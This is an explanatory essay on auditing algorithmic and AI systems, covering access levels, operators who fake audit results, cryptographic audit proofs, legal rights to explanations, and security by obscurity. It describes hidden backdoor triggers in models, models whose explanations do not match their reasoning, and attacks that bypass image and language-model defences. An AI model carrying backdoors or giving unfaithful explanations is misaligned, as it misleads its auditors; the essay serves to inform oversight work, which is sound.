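With black-box access, an auditor can submit two applications that differ only in postcode, or test a situation that hasn't arisen yet. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor needs at least this much access. Knowing the training data, the training procedure or the list of components isn't enough to predict how a system will behave. Two companies can train models on the same data and get different behaviour because they made different design choices. The auditor has to query the trained model itself, much as a car's safety is tested by crashing it. Black-box tests also reveal little of the company's technology, and the auditor can reuse them after the company redesigns the model.

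Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors can test only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A form with 20 yes-or-no questions already has more than a million possible combinations of answers, and a chatbot accepts far more inputs than that. Auditors therefore test what occurs to them and may miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only when a certain phrase appears. They also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

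The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always sufficient, and Casper and colleagues ask for more access where more scrutiny is needed. How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. Querying a hiring tool about a suitable range of applicants may be enough to find out whether it selects men more often than women. But queries alone can't show that a chatbot is unable to help anyone build a weapon, because they can't rule out that a request nobody has tried would work.

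Cen and Alur also doubt that full access is practical on a large scale, because auditors can't design a new procedure for every system. This is a good argument when auditors have thousands of hiring tools to check, but a weak one for the few most advanced AI models.

### Inside the model

Even partial access to a system's internals can reveal effects that don't show up in its decisions. Suppose a lender refuses applications that score above 0.3, and one applicant scores 0.22 with her own postcode and 0.27 with another. The lender would approve both versions, so an auditor who sees only decisions would find no difference. With access to the scores, the auditor would find that the postcode matters, and could look for applicants close enough to the threshold to be refused a loan because of it.

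White-box access gives the auditor the gradients that outside attackers have to estimate. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks are inefficient versions of white-box ones, so an auditor with white-box access can find more failures with less work. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, training it further on a small number of examples. If a harmful ability then returns, the developer had only suppressed it. This test matters most if the developer publishes the model, sells fine-tuning as a service, or might have the model stolen.

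An auditor can also study what information the model uses. Suppose the worry is that a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare the answers given to users who call themselves liberal or conservative, but can't try every conversation. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the chatbot's internal computations. If the classifier fails, Casper and colleagues argue, this is stronger evidence that the chatbot won't tailor its answers in this way. A better classifier might still succeed, so the result isn't proof, and they acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

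### Documents and training data

Some faults are easier to find in a company's records than in its model. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave a reaction, such as an angry face, five times the weight of a "like". According to Cen and Alur, Facebook's data scientists found that posts which attracted angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula in 2017 could have asked the company to justify the weighting, though the weighting alone wouldn't have shown which posts would benefit.

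Documents can also help an auditor decide what to test. If the people who rated a chatbot's answers during training all came from one country, the auditor can concentrate on subjects on which people elsewhere would disagree. If the company has already tested for racial bias, the auditor can review the results and spend more time on other tests. An auditor with access to the training data can search it for harmful material. Outside researchers have found material related to child abuse in widely used datasets. Documents are also the best evidence of what a company knew about a fault before it released the product.

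### With or without safeguards

For a chatbot, the auditor also has to know whether they are testing the model alone or the finished product, which may include a filter. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40 of 100 test requests, and a filter stops 38 of them. An auditor would see two harmful answers when testing the product and 40 when testing the model alone. The lower number is a better guide to what ordinary customers will get, and the higher one shows what could happen if somebody got past the filter. An auditor who can run both tests learns how much the product's safety depends on the filter.

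Outside evaluators of Claude Fable 5 could test only the finished product. In 2024 Casper and colleagues reported that voluntary outside audits of leading models had involved black-box access and limited documentation. They want auditors to publish what access they had, since readers can't interpret the results without knowing it.

### Operators who recognise the auditor

Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how an AI system behaves in practice. They contrast this with an audit of human recruiters, who could behave better while being watched. But an AI system's operators can also make it behave better during an audit, and Cen and Alur list manipulation among the remaining problems.

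A dishonest operator can pass an audit by falsifying only a few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how many it would have to change. Suppose an auditor allows a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups' approval rates, and a lender's true gap is 11 points. If the auditor submits 200 applications from each group, the lender has to hide a difference of 0.01 × 200 = 2 approvals, which it can do by giving two false answers out of 400, without changing anything for its real customers.

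Godinot and colleagues also describe a real case, which Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching for scams in Meta's public library of the advertisements on its platforms. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scam advertisements it found. This did remove scams, but it made the regulators' searches an unreliable measure of how many remained.

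An operator can also submit a different model from the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it ranked near the top. The version Meta released for download ranked much lower when LMArena tested it. Meta's announcement had mentioned that the leaderboard version was experimental, but many readers missed this.

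An operator that reports its decisions truthfully can still give false reasons for them. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such an operator to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. He won't admit this, and might instead blame a customer's white shoes. The customer is wearing white shoes and didn't get in, so the explanation fits everything the customer can check.

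An operator can use software to generate false explanations for discriminatory decisions. After a model has used a forbidden feature to decide about someone, the operator builds a second model that ignores that feature but gives the same answer for that person, then explains the second model instead. Le Merrer and Trédan proved that nobody can detect this from a single explanation. To expose the lie, an auditor has to find two people who match in every legitimate respect but get different decisions. For example, if a bouncer says he turned a customer away for wearing white shoes, the auditor has to find another customer in white shoes whom the bouncer let in.

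The paper tested how hard this is with neural networks trained on German credit records. Swapping one applicant's age for another's changed the decision in 1.40% of cases. Swapping sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%, and swapping all four features the paper treats as discriminatory changed it in 4.25%. The paper gives a range of 160 to 2,555 pairs for 99% confidence of seeing at least one changed decision, but these figures correspond to 99.9%. For 99%, the same rates give about 110 to 1,700 pairs. An organisation could feasibly submit that many, but one rejected applicant could not, and the lender may block anyone who submits so many similar applications.

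### Making an audit harder to fake

The simplest defence is for auditors to look like ordinary customers, but this is slow and doesn't work if a regulator has to announce its audit. An announced audit can include some check queries, to which the auditor already knows the true answers, perhaps from having used the public service. If the lender changes m of its n answers without knowing which are checks, then k checks catch it with a probability of

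1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ.

For two false answers out of 400 and five checks, this is only 2.5%.

Godinot and colleagues suggest hiding from the lender which answers the auditor reads. The auditor and the lender agree on a long list of applications, and the lender answers all of them. It stores the answers in a table and gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that it can't change an answer later. The auditor then sends an encrypted request for one position. The lender computes the requested answer in encrypted form, using every entry in the table so that it can't tell which one the auditor wanted. This takes about a tenth of a second for a one-gigabyte table and under four seconds for an eight-gigabyte one.

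The lender now has to make the whole list look fair, with a margin in case the auditor picks an unfavourable sample. Say the list has 20,000 applications, half from each group, and the auditor reads 4,000. In an ordinary audit of 4,000, the lender would need 20 false answers, or 0.5%. With the hidden selection, it would need about 760 false answers in the list, or 3.8%, for a 95% chance of passing, according to the paper's formula. Five checks would then catch the lender 18% of the time instead of 2.5%.

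That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the formula gives a number of false answers that is certainly enough but may be more than the lender needs. If about half of all applicants are approved, a standard approximation puts the number nearer 330, which five checks would catch 8% of the time. A lender willing to accept an even chance of passing would need only about 100, the same 0.5% as before. The method often roughly doubled the chance of detection in experiments, but these relied on the formula, so the real benefit was probably smaller. When one group made up only 8% of the list, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 checks.

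The auditor's checks also have to be secret. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that an operator can easily fool an auditor who relies on a public dataset for the right answers, because the operator can look up the same answers.

Even an honest audit can become worthless if the operator later changes its model. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, propose choosing queries that make the fairness estimate manipulation-proof, meaning that it is nearly right for every model that would have given the same answers during the audit. The operator can then replace its model, but it cannot make the model much less fair without contradicting an answer it has already given.

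Random sampling doesn't provide this protection. If one group has 200 people and the auditor asks about 100 of them, the answers give a reasonable estimate of the approval rate, but the lender could later approve or refuse all the others, which would move the rate by up to 50 percentage points. If the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone above some income, a few well-chosen queries can find the cut-off and leave the lender almost no room to change the rate. But if the model could treat every person differently, the auditor would have to ask about 196 of the 200 to be sure of the rate to within one point.

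Yan and Zhang's best method is also too slow to run in general, although they offer a faster one. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) notes that the problem remains open for other properties an auditor might measure, such as how well a model protects privacy.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

An auditor can use two cryptographic tools together to check a hidden model without trusting the operator's answers. A commitment is a short code that the operator calculates from its model and publishes. The code reveals nothing about the model, but it won't match if the operator later changes the model. A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator convince others that a calculation on hidden data was correct without showing them the data.

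Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, combine the two in a system called ZKAudit:

1. The operator publishes commitments to its training data and to the finished model's parameters.
2. It publishes proofs that it got those parameters by training on that data.
3. An auditor specifies a calculation, such as a check for copyrighted works in the training data or for censorship in a recommender system.
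4. The operator runs the calculation in private and publishes the result with another proof.
5. Anyone can verify a proof in about 10 milliseconds.

The operator does nearly all the work. Proving one training step on a single image took between 47 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the numerical precision. The cost of an audit started at about $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. For comparison, the team estimated that having several parties jointly train a small image model, under encryption strong enough to resist cheating, would cost $450,000 in data transfer alone. ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect whether somebody tampered with the training data before the operator committed to it.

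An operator could still prove that one model is fair and use another for its customers. *FairProof*, a 2024 system, addresses this by attaching a proof to each decision, which lets customers verify that the committed model made it and check how fair that model is in cases like theirs. But *FairProof* is slow, taking about four minutes per query for a network with only 130 parameters, according to *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024).

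OATH postpones most of the checking. When a customer sends a query, the auditor gets a commitment to it, so that the operator can't alter its records later. The customer waits about 0.23 seconds. Afterwards, the auditor checks a sample of the recorded queries, and the operator must prove that the committed model gave those answers and that its approval rates were within the agreed limit. The sample doesn't need to grow with the number of customers. For a model with 42.5 million parameters, this later check took about 9.7 seconds per query.

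*FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) calculates fairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, rather than from individual decisions. It proved the fairness of a 47-million-parameter model in 343 seconds.

This overhead seems reasonable for a credit model. But the open language model that Thinking Machines Lab tested has 235 billion parameters, about 5,000 times as many as the largest of these models. A proof also covers only what somebody has specified. If the lender's model is fair but a separate rule rejects everyone in one district, a proof that the model is fair will be valid even though the district's residents can't get loans.

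### Testing without permission

Cryptographic audits need the operator's cooperation, which independent researchers often don't have. Outside audits ordinarily rely on automated queries, false accounts and attempts to get around safeguards, which many companies' terms of service forbid.

Auditors in the United States face less legal risk than they used to. Researchers who wanted to use fictitious profiles to test job sites for discrimination went to court because they feared prosecution under the main anti-hacking law. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a site's terms of service would not by itself violate that law. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a company can still sue for breach of contract or close the researchers' accounts. In August 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising using a browser extension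 that volunteers had installed, saying the extension collected data without authorisation.

In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, proposed a safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, such as reporting a vulnerability before publishing it, and not to suspend their accounts for the research. The second promise is harder to keep, because a researcher trying to get past a safeguard sends much the same messages as a criminal. An independent body, such as a university, could approve the researchers in advance and keep their names secret until the company suspends one of them. If researchers registered with the company itself, it would know which accounts to treat well during a test.

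### Theft and trade secrets

Operators have real reasons to limit access. Cen and Alur think the training procedure is probably the most valuable secret behind a commercial model, and theft could also make a model easier to misuse. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its planned AI law, Google claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

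Companies can probably control most of the risk that an audit will leak their secrets. A company can keep the model on its own servers and let auditors send in programs to run on it, which they can first develop on a mock model. For more sensitive work, auditors can come to the company's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules can set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. These measures are not completely safe. Some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the model's parameters, so companies need a way to contest requests for them. But companies' own employees already know many of the same secrets, and competitors regularly try to hire them.

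Refusing auditors deeper access doesn't prevent distillation, because a competitor can distill a model from its ordinary answers, as Anthropic accused three companies of doing. Fear of theft is a good reason to supervise auditors who work with the model's parameters, but not to refuse them test queries.

### Who has to prove what

When an operator withholds evidence, an audit's result may depend on the auditor's starting assumptions. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit normally uses records of past applicants. The city's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't specify what the auditor should assume at the start.

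Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women. With 50 applicants of each sex, the difference could easily be due to chance, and an auditor who presumes the tool is fair has to let it pass. With 5,000 of each, the difference almost certainly wouldn't be due to chance. An employer with a biased tool is therefore more likely to pass if it hands over 100 records than if it hands over 10,000. Employers may also leave out certain periods as long as they disclose it, and the audit excludes applicants whose race or sex isn't on record.

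Cen and Alur point out that if the auditor instead presumed the tool was biased until the evidence showed otherwise, 100 records would be too few to clear it, and the employer would want to supply more. This presumption would be hard on a small company that has only ever had 100 applicants. The rules allow such a company to use test data instead, so the auditor could run invented applications through the tool if the company granted black-box access.

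## What the law lets people learn about a secret decision

A rejected applicant seldom has an auditor working for her, but the law may give her rights of her own. She may want to know whether a machine assessed her, how it reached its result, or what is in its code. Courts treat these as separate questions, and a person can win on one and lose on another.

### Must people be told that a system acted?

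Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes, hides or demotes a post because it considers the content illegal or against its rules must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must explain what the platform did and for how long, which facts and rules it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how the user can appeal. This rules out most shadowbans. The requirement doesn't cover deceptive high-volume commercial content, so platforms can still silently hide a spammer's posts, but only if they have identified the spammer correctly.

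Danny Mekić, a Dutch journalist who was also researching automated decisions for a doctorate, tested the new law against X, formerly Twitter. On 11 October 2023 he posted a link to a news article about criticism of an EU plan to scan private messages for images of child abuse. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and X's detection system restricted his account. His name stopped appearing as a suggestion, and his posts disappeared from search results and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him. X didn't tell him about the restriction, and he learned of it from other users two days later. On 16 October X reviewed the post, found nothing wrong with it and lifted the restriction, again without telling him.

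X argued before the Court of Amsterdam (2024) that it had informed him three times. The first message was a standard reply to his own complaint and didn't mention a restriction. The second described in general terms how X looks for such material and said that X has safeguards to avoid restricting journalists and researchers, but X couldn't prove that he had received it. The third, sent three months after the restriction, identified the post but not the extent of the restriction or how he could appeal. The judge found that X had breached Article 17. X also argued that it was too large to send everyone such notices, but the judge rejected this because the Act requires more of large platforms.

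However, the judge refused to formally declare that X had acted unlawfully, because Mekić by then knew the reason for the restriction. Mekić won $1.87, the part of his subscription fee that covered the restricted days, and about €162 in costs. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, calls this the first award of damages under the Act that he knows of, though the judge based it on breach of contract. Regulators can impose far larger fines under the Act, but if a platform can avoid a declaration by explaining late, a lawsuit from an individual user poses little risk to it.

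New York City's Local Law 144, the source of the bias audits described earlier, also requires employers to notify applicants before using an automated hiring tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. The others may not have broken the law, because some may not use such tools. The law also covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision, so an employer can decide that its tool isn't covered. An applicant who finds no notice can't tell whether a person read her application, an exempt tool scored it, or the employer ignored the law.

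The city had trouble telling these apart too. State auditors re-examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide for employers. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the December 2025 audit called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints. In a newsletter reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the state comptroller's office said the city struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, which left many applicants unaware of the tools.

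On 20 January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI under an older law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). Eightfold's software ranks job applicants for large employers. The plaintiffs allege that the company secretly scored applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success, according to Workforce Bulletin's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*. They also allege that the company labelled people "team player" or "introvert" before anyone had read their applications, according to the law firm Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

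They argue that these scores and profiles are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, like the background checks that employers buy from credit agencies. An employer that wants to reject someone because of such a report must first give the applicant a copy, and the applicant can dispute any errors. If the argument succeeds, applicants would see what was in their reports, rather than learning only that a tool was in use, as they do under New York's law. In April 2026 the case was before a federal court in California, the allegations were unproven, and the lawsuit had not yet established any right to see the scores. Colorado had passed a broader law that would have made companies disclose and explain such decisions, but a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

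A bank that suspects a customer of laundering money must report it to the authorities, and in many countries it commits a crime if it tells the customer. In Britain this offence, known as tipping off, carries up to two years in prison. Software typically picks out unusual transactions, and staff decide which ones to report. American institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in 2023.

The rule protects the investigation more than the detection software. A launderer who learns of a report can move the money before the police act, even if he doesn't know what gave him away. That is a good reason for silence during an investigation. But if the bank stops a customer's transfer by mistake, she can't correct the error, and the bank's staff may have to give her vague answers to avoid breaking the law.

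Jayesh Shah, a businessman in Zimbabwe, sued HSBC for more than $300 million in claimed losses after it delayed several of his transfers in 2006 and 2007 and wouldn't explain why. It took him about five years and a High Court trial to learn that the bank had reported him on suspicion of money laundering, which the law had barred it from telling him. He heard the bank's money-laundering officer defend the suspicion in court, although the judges let the bank black out the names of other staff involved. He lost in 2012 because the court accepted that the suspicion was genuine and that the bank had no duty to tell him about it.

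### Must the logic be explained?

In the United States, a person who is refused a loan has a stronger right to an explanation than most people who are judged by software. Under federal credit rules, the lender must give her the main specific reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. But it doesn't have to explain how much each reason counted, so "too many recent applications" would probably be an acceptable reason even if one fewer application wouldn't have changed the decision.

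Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, learned less. His sentencing judge saw COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. Loomis saw the scores too, but the company behind COMPAS treated its way of calculating them as a trade secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court ruled that judges could use COMPAS if the report came with written warnings about its limits, including the secrecy of its method. Loomis could check the facts about himself that went into the scores, but he never learned what weight each one had.

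European law goes further. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them, but only when those decisions are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. Companies have therefore argued about who made the decision.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people for banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. It gave her the score and a rough outline of the method, but kept the details secret and argued that the banks made the decisions. The bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so if SCHUFA had been right, nobody would have owed her an explanation.

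In December 2023 the EU's highest court closed this gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, as quoted in Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The court only interpreted the law, and her case went back to a German court, so the ruling gave her no more detail about her score. But SCHUFA could no longer avoid the question by saying that the bank made the decision. It remains debatable how heavily a bank must rely on the score to meet this test. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score clearly meets it, while one that treats the score as a minor factor among ten presumably doesn't.

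The next case, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), concerned what the explanation must contain. An Austrian woman, referred to as CK, was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak. The information the agency then gave her suggested that her credit was good, which made the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian court ruled that she was owed a proper explanation, and the court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what it required in practice. The Court of Justice answered three years later.

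The Court of Justice of the European Union says a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't follow either. The judges suggested that telling the person how much different data about her would have changed the result might be enough.

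Suppose the online lender refuses an applicant who scored 0.31 against its threshold of 0.30. These are three things it could tell her:

| Explanation | Would it be enough? |
|---|---|
| "We consider your income, payment history and other factors." | No, because it would fit any applicant |
| A list of the model's 2,000 weights | No, because she couldn't use it |
| "Two late card payments added 0.04 to your score. Without them, we would have approved the loan." | Probably, if the lender also says what other data it used |

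With the third explanation, she can check whether she really paid late and see what to dispute. It also reveals roughly how close she was to the threshold, which the lender may have wanted to hide. An attacker with many accounts could collect such explanations, but each would cover only the applicant it was written for.

She still can't verify that the explanation is true. The words "actually applied" forbid a lender from inventing a respectable reason, but Le Merrer and Trédan proved that one person with one explanation can't detect such a lie. CK had an unusual advantage because her explanation visibly contradicted the result.

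Dun & Bradstreet had relied on an Austrian provision under which people generally had no right of access if it would endanger a trade secret, as datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains. The EU court ruled out such a blanket exception. A company that considers something secret must show it to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* compares this to a closed court session. CK won a clear rule, but she didn't learn from the judgment why a company thought she couldn't afford €10 a month, and enforcement was left to the court in Vienna.

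Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation. A person seriously harmed by a decision can ask what role a high-risk AI system, such as one that scores loan or job applicants, played in it and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so an employer couldn't escape the requirement by having somebody approve the software's choices. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter but relies on it to define which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

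Mekić's second case shows in detail how a court weighs a trade secret. Besides suing X for breach of contract, he had asked it under the GDPR for everything it held about the restriction. The same court, cited here under its Dutch name (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024), decided this case a day before the other one. X argued that the restriction wasn't an automated decision, because people had chosen the system's settings. The judge disagreed, because nobody had been involved in the decision about Mekić and it had affected him seriously enough to count. He used the account professionally, and a suspicion of this kind could have had grave consequences, such as trouble entering the United States.

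The court ordered X to explain the decision and to hand over any reputation scores and labels attached to his account, along with his entries in Guano, a log of every action taken on an account. X would owe him €4,000 for each day of delay. The judge noted that he had no right to the algorithm that examined his post, but he hadn't asked for it.

X released the log with large parts blacked out and appealed. Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025) argued that such a log shows attackers the results of moderation and not its logic. They made this argument in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, an expert opinion written for the case without payment. Mekić had received only about 10% of his data before the appeal ruling, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

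ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes how the appeal judges read the uncensored log themselves and went through X's objections one by one. X couldn't explain how showing this one user the labels on his posts would help anyone evade its systems. The advertising labels showed only how confident the system was, and the spam labels were few and partly out of date. The user already knew much of the account security data. X won on two points. It could leave out employees' names, and it could give only the dates of automated actions, because the exact times would show how fast its defences react and so might help people who run bots.

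The judges' treatment of the security argument seems sensible. They accepted it for the one kind of data where X could describe the harm, and Mekić lost almost nothing, since he had little use for the exact second at which a machine restricted him. The ruling came on 14 April 2026, two and a half years after a five-day restriction, and few other users would have kept going for that long. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, the Dutch government's reply to questions from parliament, van Bruggen (2026) confirmed that X had to comply at once, but left it to Mekić to enforce the judgment if X didn't.

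### Must the code be released?

Spain offers poorer households a discount on their electricity bills, and a government computer program called BOSCO decides who qualifies. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that the program was refusing people who were entitled to the discount, and in 2018 the foundation asked for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property, which Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) calls an excuse. The government also argued that publishing the code would make the program easier to attack.

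Two lower courts sided with the government, but Spain's supreme court overruled them on 11 September 2025 and ordered the release of the code, seven years after the foundation had asked for it (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). The judges accepted that disclosure can expose weaknesses, but reasoned that it also gives the administration a reason to design its software more carefully and lets independent experts find faults. They concluded that a general fear of attack didn't outweigh the public's interest in knowing how the state decides who gets a benefit.

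BOSCO applies fixed rules to facts such as income and family size, so its source code contains the whole decision. Someone who reads the code can find the line that wrongly rejects a widow and compare it with the law. The code of a machine-learning system would reveal much less, because the decision also depends on the model's parameters and the threshold. To give a rejected loan applicant what the foundation got in Spain, a court would have to order the release of those too or, better still, let her submit test cases.

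There was also little to game, because the conditions for the discount were already public law and knowing them doesn't lower anyone's income. Public bodies have a better argument for secrecy when software looks for signs of fraud, because a fraudster who knows the signs can avoid them.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to pick out suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, asked for the department's internal fairness checks under freedom of information law, and the Guardian reported on the documents in December 2024. They showed that the system wrongly flagged people at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. But the department had blacked out which age groups fared worse, and it didn't reveal whether disabled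 people were more or less likely to be wrongly flagged. Officials said this was to stop fraudsters from gaming the system.

The argument is weak for an ordinary claimant, since the department already knows her date of birth and she can't change it. It is stronger for gangs that claim with stolen identities, because they could choose victims of the age that the system is least likely to flag. The department could have released the figures to an independent reviewer, much as the EU court requires with trade secrets. Instead, the charity learned that the system's errors affect some groups more than others, but not which groups. A claimant who suspects that she belongs to one of the more affected groups has no way to find out.

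The Dutch government made the same argument for SyRI, a system that combined records from many public bodies to find people likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model or the indicators because, it said, people could then adjust their behaviour. It also didn't notify the people SyRI flagged. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two private citizens sued, and on 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life.

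The judges couldn't determine whether the model was biased, because the government had withheld the evidence from them as well. They accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, but ruled that a law allowing such an intrusion must let somebody check how the system works, and this one didn't. The secrecy meant to protect the system therefore helped end it, and the government didn't appeal. The people who sued never found out what SyRI's indicators were or whether it had flagged them.

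## Does secrecy make these systems more secure?

The court in The Hague ended SyRI without deciding whether its secrecy hindered fraudsters. Security specialists have argued about whether secrecy makes systems safer since the nineteenth century, when the debate was about ciphers.

### What Kerckhoffs asked for

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and must cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The third was that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they liked. The modern version, as Petitcolas gives it in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, is that security must depend only on the choice of key, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

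Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to tables, codebooks and machines, not the key. An army has to give this equipment to many officers, and the enemy could capture a copy in any battle. He therefore rejected the codebook the French army was using. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

The operator of a machine-learning system may be hiding several things, and some are much harder to replace than others.

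| What the operator hides | What it can do after a leak |
|---|---|
| A key, or the seed for random choices | Pick another in seconds |
| A threshold | Change one number, which also changes who gets blocked |
| A model's weights | Train another model, which may share the old one's weaknesses |
| The method, such as the choice of features or layers | Redesign the system |
| The system's existence | Nothing |

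A key is easy to replace because any other key works just as well. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and knowing the old one doesn't help anyone guess the new one. A spam threshold with two decimal places has only about a hundred values, and few of them would be practical. A spammer who knew the old threshold could guess roughly where the new one is and find it with a few queries.

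A trained model and its replacement both have to be accurate, so they have to agree most of the time. If each misclassifies 1% of messages, they can disagree on at most 2%. An attack might depend on the messages they disagree on, but Papernot and colleagues found that images altered to fool one model usually fooled others too. Retraining can also be expensive. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* cites 2019 figures of $40 to $100,000 for an ordinary model.

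Kerckhoffs considered it essential that an army could change its keys, but warned that nobody should count on it doing so during a long campaign. Companies have the same problem with models. Google could have retrained Chrome's phishing filter at any time, yet the old way of evading it still worked seven years later.

### The case against relying on secrecy

Even critics of secrecy accept that it can make an attack harder. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that if a company builds the best defences it can and keeps them secret, attackers must do extra work to find out what they are. They object to secrecy as the main protection, because it gives false confidence and keeps away the people who would have found the flaws.

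Kerckhoffs gave an example of false confidence in a cipher. During a war between Russia and Turkey, France's war ministry received a coded dispatch while the head of its cipher office was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try to decipher it without the key, and the officer succeeded within a few hours. Kerckhoffs thought people overrated such ciphers partly because nobody was doing serious work on breaking them.

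Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* gives a modern example. Banks had for years used special processors to protect cash-machine customers' PINs, and few people outside the payment industry had taken an interest in these devices. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

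Secrecy also makes it easier to postpone repairs. Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, writes that his team often dealt with companies that kept quiet about flaws and fixed them only when forced to, for example by television coverage. His team once gave a company a grace period before publishing a flaw, and the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame.

Something similar has happened in machine learning, where published defences often look strong until somebody designs an attack specifically for them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences for image classifiers. Seven relied on spoiling the gradients that attackers follow, for example by adding randomness or a step with no computable gradient. The models' weak spots remained, and by estimating the gradients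 in other ways, the team broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Defences for language models have fared little better in 2025 and 2026, with one team getting past 12 of them, most more than 90% of the time.

Keeping a defence secret doesn't remove its weaknesses. Schneier (2020), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, says that people regularly break new defences soon after they become public. The weaknesses were there before publication, and without it the inventors would have gone on believing that their defences worked. Schneier compares the field to cryptography in the 1990s, which eventually settled down as people came to understand attack and defence better. The recent results suggest that machine learning hasn't reached that point.

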